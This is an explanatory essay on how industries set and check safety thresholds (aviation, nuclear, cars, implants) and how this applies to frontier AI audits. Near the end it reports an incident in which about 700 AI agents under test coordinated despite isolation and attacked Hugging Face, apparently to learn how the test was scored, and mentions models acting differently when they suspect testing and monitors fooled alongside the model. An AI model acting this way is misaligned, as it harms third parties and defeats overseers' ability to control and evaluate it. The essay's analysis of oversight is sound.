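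In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do next.

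Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to make the model behave as intended more reliably. Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he was willing to extend it, and that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones.

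By Amodei's account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half of its lead. On the simplest version of the free-rider argument, a company will not give up that much of its lead when nobody can punish it for refusing, so the delay is evidence against that version. It is weaker evidence that voluntary commitments work, because Anthropic was not carrying out a promise to pause. It chose when to stop, for how long and what would count as enough improvement. The company had also gone public less than two weeks earlier, and a reputation for caution may be worth a good deal to it.

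Amodei does not seem to think that voluntary action is enough either. In the same essay he proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators with employee-level access, and would limit how fast companies let AI improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But Amodei's proposed law would also cover companies that don't do theirs, much as the NRC could close a plant whose owner ignored INPO.

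## How do industries decide that something is safe enough?

The 16 AI companies that promised in Seoul to keep severe risks within limits were each free to choose their own limits. By contrast, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, according to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which compares those four industries with AI. Some regulators set a numerical limit on risk. Others require companies to keep reducing risk until more effort would be unreasonable, to follow a set design process, or to argue in writing that their systems are safe enough. Most hazardous industries now combine several of these methods.

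### Where the numbers came from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, sorts system failures by how much harm they would do. A "catastrophic" failure would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), such a failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

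British officials worked out that figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

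10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 100 was an assumption of convenience. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record.

American nuclear regulators set their safety goals by comparison with the risks people already face. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes two goals from 1986. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer. An American's yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allows a yearly risk of about 5 in 10 million.

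These health risks are hard to calculate for a single plant, so engineers usually work with two simpler limits. One covers damage to the reactor core, and the other covers a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can leave. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, from the website What is Nuclear, explains that the first limit stands in for later cancer deaths and the second for early deaths.

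Britain's figures go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. In 1986 the inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace-safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries. According to Risktec, a consultancy, HSE set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year because miners, quarry workers, demolition crews and deep-sea fishermen already faced about that risk. Risktec considers the limit lenient for oil and gas plants.

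| Industry | Event | Limit or goal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Catastrophic system failure | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | FAA |
| Aviation | Hazardous failure, which could kill a few people | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | FAA |
| Aviation | Major failure, which could injure people | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | FAA |
| US nuclear power | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | NRC |
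| US nuclear power | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | NRC |
| Hazardous industries, following HSE | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | Risktec |
| Hazardous industries, following HSE | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | Risktec |

All of these figures started from risks that people already lived with. This makes them easier to defend, but it doesn't show that anyone had agreed to the risks. A fisherman may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby.

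A threshold also depends on which harms regulators count. The NRC's goals limit the risk to an average person near the plant, so a reactor beside 50 farms and one beside a town of 50,000 can meet them equally well, though an accident near the town could kill far more people. Separate NRC rules favour remote sites. In 1980 the agency's advisers proposed giving extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that caused 1,000 early deaths would have counted as about 4,000. The NRC left this weighting out of its final goals.

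They also leave out land that people have to abandon. In 2000 NRC staff proposed adding a general statement about protecting the environment, but the commissioners did not adopt it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011 they reconsidered the question and chose to update their guidance on costs and benefits instead.

### As far as reasonably practicable

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that a 1974 British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as reasonably practicable", so staying below the limit isn't enough. The test for what is reasonably practicable comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed when part of a mine roadway collapsed. According to the judgment quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion"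 to the risk.

Suppose 20 workers each face a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of a fatal fall, and a new platform would cut that to 1 in 10,000 for ten years. The platform would prevent 0.18 deaths on average (20 × 10 × 0.0009). If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £360,000. The employer must build the platform if it costs £400,000, since that is only slightly more than the benefit, but probably would not have to if it costs £20 million. At £1 million the answer is unclear, because the courts have set no fixed ratio of cost to benefit.

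In the United States, the regulator has to justify requiring safety improvements at existing reactors. Once a plant is adequately safe, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require a change only if it finds that the change would substantially increase protection and justify its cost. In Britain, the owner has to make an improvement unless it can show that the cost is far too high for the safety gained. The British rule is stricter when the evidence is unclear, and it automatically requires more as safety equipment gets cheaper. However, the company usually estimates the costs and risks itself, and it has an interest in a high estimate of cost and a low estimate of risk.

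### Three billion hours without a failure

The obvious way to check a threshold is to run the system and count failures. This works for common failures but not for very rare ones. If a system has probability p of failing in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

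(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small

To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours. If engineers then changed the software, they would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

It takes a great deal of driving to show that an automated car is as safe as a human driver. In 2023 about 1.26 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of travel. An automated car would need to drive 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 11 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles. If the cars really were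 20 percent safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer at all would typically take roughly 5 billion miles.

Large fleets can eventually collect this evidence. Waymo's driverless cars had driven more than 100 million miles by mid-2025. But the public shares the road with the cars while the evidence accumulates, so the company needs some other reason to believe the cars are safe before deploying them. Minor crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner, but a driverless car could have fewer of them than a human driver and still kill more people.

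For this reason the FAA does not rely on the number alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. A design calculated to meet the one-in-a-billion figure can still fail to comply if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Engineers therefore examine the design itself, asking what each part would do to the aircraft if it broke and working backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

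### A small fault tree

A diagram that works backwards in this way is called a fault tree. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years and then depends on two backup pumps. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of not starting. Cooling fails if both pumps fail separately, or if one cause, such as a flood, disables both. Suppose the chance of a shared cause is 1 in 1,000. Then:

chance that backup cooling fails ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011

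With one demand every ten years, the reactor loses all cooling about 1.1 times in 10,000 years. If every such loss damages the core, the design just misses the NRC's goal of no more than one core-damage event in 10,000 years.

Without the shared cause, the risk would have been 1 in 100,000. The shared cause accounts for about 91 percent of the risk, so a third identical pump in the same room would hardly reduce it. A pump of a different design on higher ground would cut the risk a hundredfold if it also failed 1 time in 100 and the flood could not reach it. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators.

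Probabilistic risk assessment combines many such trees. It also uses event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure and branch according to whether each safeguard works. Before a 1975 NRC study known as WASH-1400, nobody had a method for using these trees to estimate the overall risk of an ordinary American reactor.

The results of a risk assessment depend on whether analysts have thought of every important way a system could fail. In 1987 the NRC's advisers warned of "inevitable incompleteness in analysis". The safety analysis of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had left out programming errors. Risk assessment is usually more reliable for comparing two designs than for estimating the true risk of either, because the same omissions often affect both.

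American nuclear rules now give these calculations a larger role. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes an optional licensing path that took effect on 29 April 2026. For many kinds of accident, applicants can show safety using comprehensive risk measures that the NRC finds acceptable. The new path drops general design requirements written with older reactors in mind, and it does not cite specific engineering codes, such as those of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Applicants still can't rely on a single piece of equipment or human action to deal with these accidents. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the agency changed its proposal on health objectives before finishing the rule. In August 2026 the NRC published draft guidance on how to develop the risk measures. The new path gives designers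 more freedom but makes the NRC's job harder, because its staff must judge a company's analysis as well as its equipment.

Fault trees work less well for software. A pump wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas a program with a bug fails every time the triggering conditions arise. A second copy has the same bug, and even separately written programs may fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Aviation regulators therefore ask for evidence about how a company wrote and checked its software, an approach the FAA calls development assurance. A careful process makes mistakes less likely, but no one can calculate a reliable failure rate from it.

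### Car software and the missing fault

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic systems first published in 2011, to decide how careful that process must be. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the injury (S1 to S3), how often a car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). These ratings together give an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. The standard uses a table, but adding the three digits gives the same answer: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Lower totals need only ordinary quality control.

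A power-steering fault that turns the wheels sharply at motorway speed could kill people (S3), cars often travel at that speed (E4), and fewer than 90 percent of drivers could avoid a crash (C3). The total is 10, so the steering needs level D. Engineers can lower the required level by making the fault less dangerous. If they limit the motor's strength so that at least 99 percent of drivers can hold the wheel straight, the last rating falls to C1, the total to 8 and the level to B.

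A higher safety level requires more demanding tests and reviews, and a lower rate of random hardware failures. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue that this approach suits machine learning badly. They examined IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, whose numerical targets apply to random hardware faults. The standard does not explicitly state how well its required software measures work, so nobody can tell whether a new measure for machine learning is as effective as an old one for ordinary code.

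Machine learning also had trouble reaching the targets. At the strictest level of IEC 61508, a safety function may fail only once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. According to Adler and Klaes, common image classifiers were wrong between once in 10 and once in 1,000 times. Even the best classifiers therefore failed at least ten times too often. The comparison is somewhat harsh because a car takes many images of an object and may also have radar. However, it could misclassify a person in an unusual position in every image.

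A car can also cause a crash when every part works as designed. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept changing how it classified her, and its designers had not prepared it for pedestrians outside a crossing. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and no part of the car had broken. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that the system could handle badly, then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They also search for dangerous situations that nobody has listed yet, though they can't know when they have found them all.

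### A careful and competent driver

Newer standards for automated driving rely more on argument. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists many subjects the argument must address but does not set a crash rate or number of test miles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI inside vehicles. It extends the two older ISO standards to matters such as training data and also calls for a safety argument.

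Other industries are moving in the same direction. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* reports that some standards still exclude AI from the most safety-critical functions, while the people writing newer ones are looking for credible ways to include it in a safety case. Aviation is further behind on full autonomy. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) reports that Europe's aviation regulator published its first usable guidance for simpler machine-learning applications in 2021 and planned to publish guidance for fully autonomous ones in 2028.

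The UN forum that writes vehicle rules for Europe, Japan and many other countries uses a human benchmark. Its 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car to avoid crashes that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a much broader regulation, which combines a safety case, tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring once cars are on the road. A competent and careful driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or tired, so the benchmark is stricter than the road-death rate. It is also vaguer, because nobody publishes crash statistics for competent and careful drivers.

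American regulators have concentrated on crash reports and equipment. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. In September 2025 it announced plans to change standards written for cars with human drivers, covering gear displays, windscreen wipers and lights. The changes would make it easier to sell a car without a steering wheel, but they wouldn't set a standard for how well its software must drive.

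### The Nimrod's safety case

Safety cases spread after engineers and regulators came to doubt that following design rules was enough. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, the British government required every offshore operator to write a safety case. A safety case can deal with a new design that existing rules don't cover, but the company that wants to use the system usually writes the argument that it is safe.

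The best-known failure involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the fire. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job". He found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it handed over the safety case. The independent adviser, QinetiQ,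 endorsed the safety case without checking it properly.

Leveson argues that this is a weakness of the method as well as the people. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and give less attention to everything else. She recommends looking for ways it could be unsafe instead. A long document can also reassure managers without telling them anything new.

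Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand, and have the people who operated the aircraft write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases". Defenders of safety cases add that a written argument exposes assumptions that a checklist would hide. For example, the claim that a fuel system is safe because it has flown for 30 years is easy to attack once someone has written it down.

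*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. It notes that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but practitioners also write them. The Nimrod safety case was a single failure, so it can't show how often the method fails, but it does show that an "independent" adviser may add very little if nobody checks the adviser's work. A company could reduce bias in its safety case by paying a second team to argue that the system is unsafe and giving both arguments to the decision-maker.

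### Drawing the line for frontier models

Companies and governments have considered three kinds of threshold for frontier AI models. The simplest is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of what a model can do. A capability threshold depends on whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm, as aviation standards do.

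To illustrate a risk threshold, Buhl and colleagues sketch an AI safety case in which a model is unacceptable if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. By the rule of three, confirming from experience that a model's risk is below this threshold would take 30 million years of use without such an event. The developer would therefore have to estimate the risk from its causes. For instance, it could multiply the number of people who might attempt an attack by the share whom the model would help decisively and the share of those who would then succeed. If each of the three guesses could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

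This uncertainty helps explain why company frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. A dangerous ability does more harm if criminals can easily get the model, and less if the model has good safeguards. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety and judging any added risk against a suitable baseline, such as what the same people could do without the model. They also recommend thresholds for harms such as large-scale discrimination and misinformation, which most company frameworks leave out. These harms are even harder to put on a single scale, because people disagree about how much misinformation is too much.

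The easiest safety case for a model is that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues' sketch supports this with tests of dangerous abilities, attacks by outside experts and forecasts of how much better the model could become with new tools. It leaves room for a year of such improvements and a limited amount of extra training. Once those margins are used up, the developer has to write a new safety case. The argument gets weaker as models improve. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

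A developer then has to argue that its safeguards work. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get forbidden help and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers, the success rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Up to 300 of a million real attempts could still succeed. Attackers also learn from one another, so once one finds a method that works, later attempts are no longer independent.

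Safeguards can also fail from the same cause, as when a flood disables two pumps in the same room. If a model misses 1 percent of dangerous requests and a second AI system that monitors it independently misses 1 percent, 1 in 10,000 gets through. If the two have similar training and the same trick fools both, 1 in 100 does. A developer should check whether the monitor misses the same requests as the model before multiplying the two figures.

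The hardest argument to support is that a capable model will not choose to cause harm. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, based partly on how the models behaved in tests. That evidence is weaker if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Developers can now supply results from capability tests, attacks on their safeguards, and monitoring, but they don't have failure rates for catastrophes as engineers do for pumps. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

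## Who checks compliance, and how do failures become known?

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from the company that wants approval, so somebody else has to check it. Conformity assessment is any testing, inspection or audit that shows whether a company meets a standard. At least five kinds of checker do this work, besides the nuclear industry's peer inspectors.

| Checker | Example | Who pays | Access | Who can remove the checker |
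|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspector | FDA inspector at a device factory | Mostly taxpayers | A legal right to enter and to see many records | The agency |
| Private body | EU notified body | The manufacturer | What the law and the contract provide | The manufacturer, by changing to another body, or the state |
| Maker's employee acting for the regulator | Boeing engineer acting for the FAA | The manufacturer | Daily contact with designs and designers | The manufacturer or the regulator |
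| Insurer | Boiler insurer | The owner, through the premium | What the policy provides | The owner, who then needs other cover |
| Examiner inside the firm | US bank examiner | The bank, often through compulsory fees | A legal right to the bank's records | The agency |

Many American banks pay for their own examination, so a checker paid by the firm is not always weak. It matters more whether the firm can choose a gentler checker, as banks have sometimes done. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and so came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis.

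The best evidence on how to make auditors' reports more accurate comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

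### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

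The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, it acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, needed abnormal readings from two kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees and relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected the tail and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again.

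Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and it kept that rating after the change. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react and found the result catastrophic. Under the FAA's rule on single failures, a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a system that depended on one sensor.

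The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA that described the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they had not known. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

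The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. It once appointed these employees itself, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the agency, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them. When Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, 39 percent of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

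Investigators for the House of Representatives blamed excessive delegation, among other things. But a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary considered delegation sound and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. Aviation became far safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation, which is a reason to doubt that the practice is the whole explanation. However, most of that improvement came under the older arrangement, in which manufacturers had less control over the people who checked their designs.

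After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, happened three months after the analysis.

Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020. The FAA now approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and a supervisor who interferes with one can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law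 concluded that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against these employees, because managers could still affect their pay and chances of being laid off.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women in 65 countries received PIP implants. A 2012 British government review found that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

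TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was PIP's notified body and checked the design file and the quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

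In 2000, ten years before the fraud came out, an FDA inspector visited PIP because it wanted to sell saline implants in the United States. The agency then sent PIP a warning letter listing at least 11 faults in how it made the implants. The inspection raised serious doubts about the factory, but it concerned a different product, so it does not prove that the FDA would have found the industrial gel.

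Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed which silicone it was using. Germany's highest civil court asked the European Court of Justice what EU law had required. In February 2017 the judges answered that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. Schmitt lost her case that June. French courts reached conflicting decisions, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

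The European court read the law as requiring notified bodies to investigate more closely only when there was evidence of a problem, which they were unlikely to find through lighter checks. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices therefore requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years, along with tests of samples. If visits are exactly five years apart and a fraud is equally likely to start at any time, it will last two and a half years on average before the first unannounced visit. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body.

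Boeing's representatives worked beside the designers and could see almost everything, but Boeing controlled their careers. TÜV Rheinland was a separate company from PIP, but it saw only what PIP showed it. Both the FAA and TÜV Rheinland relied on the manufacturer to tell them when the product differed from the version they had reviewed. Surprise visits and laboratory tests might well have exposed PIP's lies about its materials, but they would have done little to reveal the problem with MCAS, which worked as Boeing had designed it. After the 2016 change to MCAS, the FAA needed its own engineers to reassess what one faulty sensor could do.

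### Learning from accidents and near misses

Both failures became widely known only after people had been hurt, so it is important to learn as much as possible from each case. In aviation, crash investigators usually work for a body separate from the regulator, because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) became fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975 for this reason. It can subpoena evidence, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers from its investigations.

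Under an international agreement, the sole purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits. People have less reason to hide a mistake if the report can't be used against them in a lawsuit. Investigators can also look for several causes instead of one culprit. Indonesia's report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part and the way the crew divided their work.

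Near misses can reveal the same dangers as fatal accidents, if someone passes the news on. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

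The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has collected more than two million reports. They help identify hazards but are a poor guide to how common those hazards are, since a rise in reports may mean only that more people chose to write.

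Reports of harm from medical devices have this problem too, and under-reporting makes it worse. In 1986 Congress's auditors found that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. A 1990 law required hospitals and other facilities to report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors still have no such duty. Fifty reports could mean 500 cases if one in ten reaches the agency, or 5,000 if one in a hundred does. For about 20 years the FDA also let some manufacturers submit summary reports that did not appear in its public database. It released 5.7 million of these records in 2019.

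### An early accident inquiry for AI

No independent board investigates AI accidents. The closest equivalent so far is an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third was a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

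OpenAI first invited them for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them fuller records. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates the investigators could study and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to its own systems, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could redact any non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could describe the terms of their work, and they reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted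 it.

They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. NTSB investigators have less need to worry about this, because an airline can't keep them away from a crash.

The inquiry gave a much better account of what the agents did than of why OpenAI's training and precautions had allowed it. METR has since called for full root-cause investigations. According to The Decoder, these could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

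### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research had a stake in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

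Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a broader system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). An auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims and examine its models, internal use of AI, security and decision-making. They defined four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

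Brundage and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem that Gujarat had with its auditors. They call for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that Congress created to oversee accounting firms in 2002, after Enron collapsed and its auditor turned out to have earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which could gain work from such a system.

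The terms METR works under improved a good deal during 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a contract that still let Anthropic veto it, though the company redacted nothing. In October Anthropic gave a METR team what it called employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

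Anthropic soon used that power to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know the published evidence is incomplete, but they can't check the conclusions for themselves.

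In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This published disagreement is modest evidence in METR's favour, because a checker that never contradicted the company it was reviewing would be of little use.

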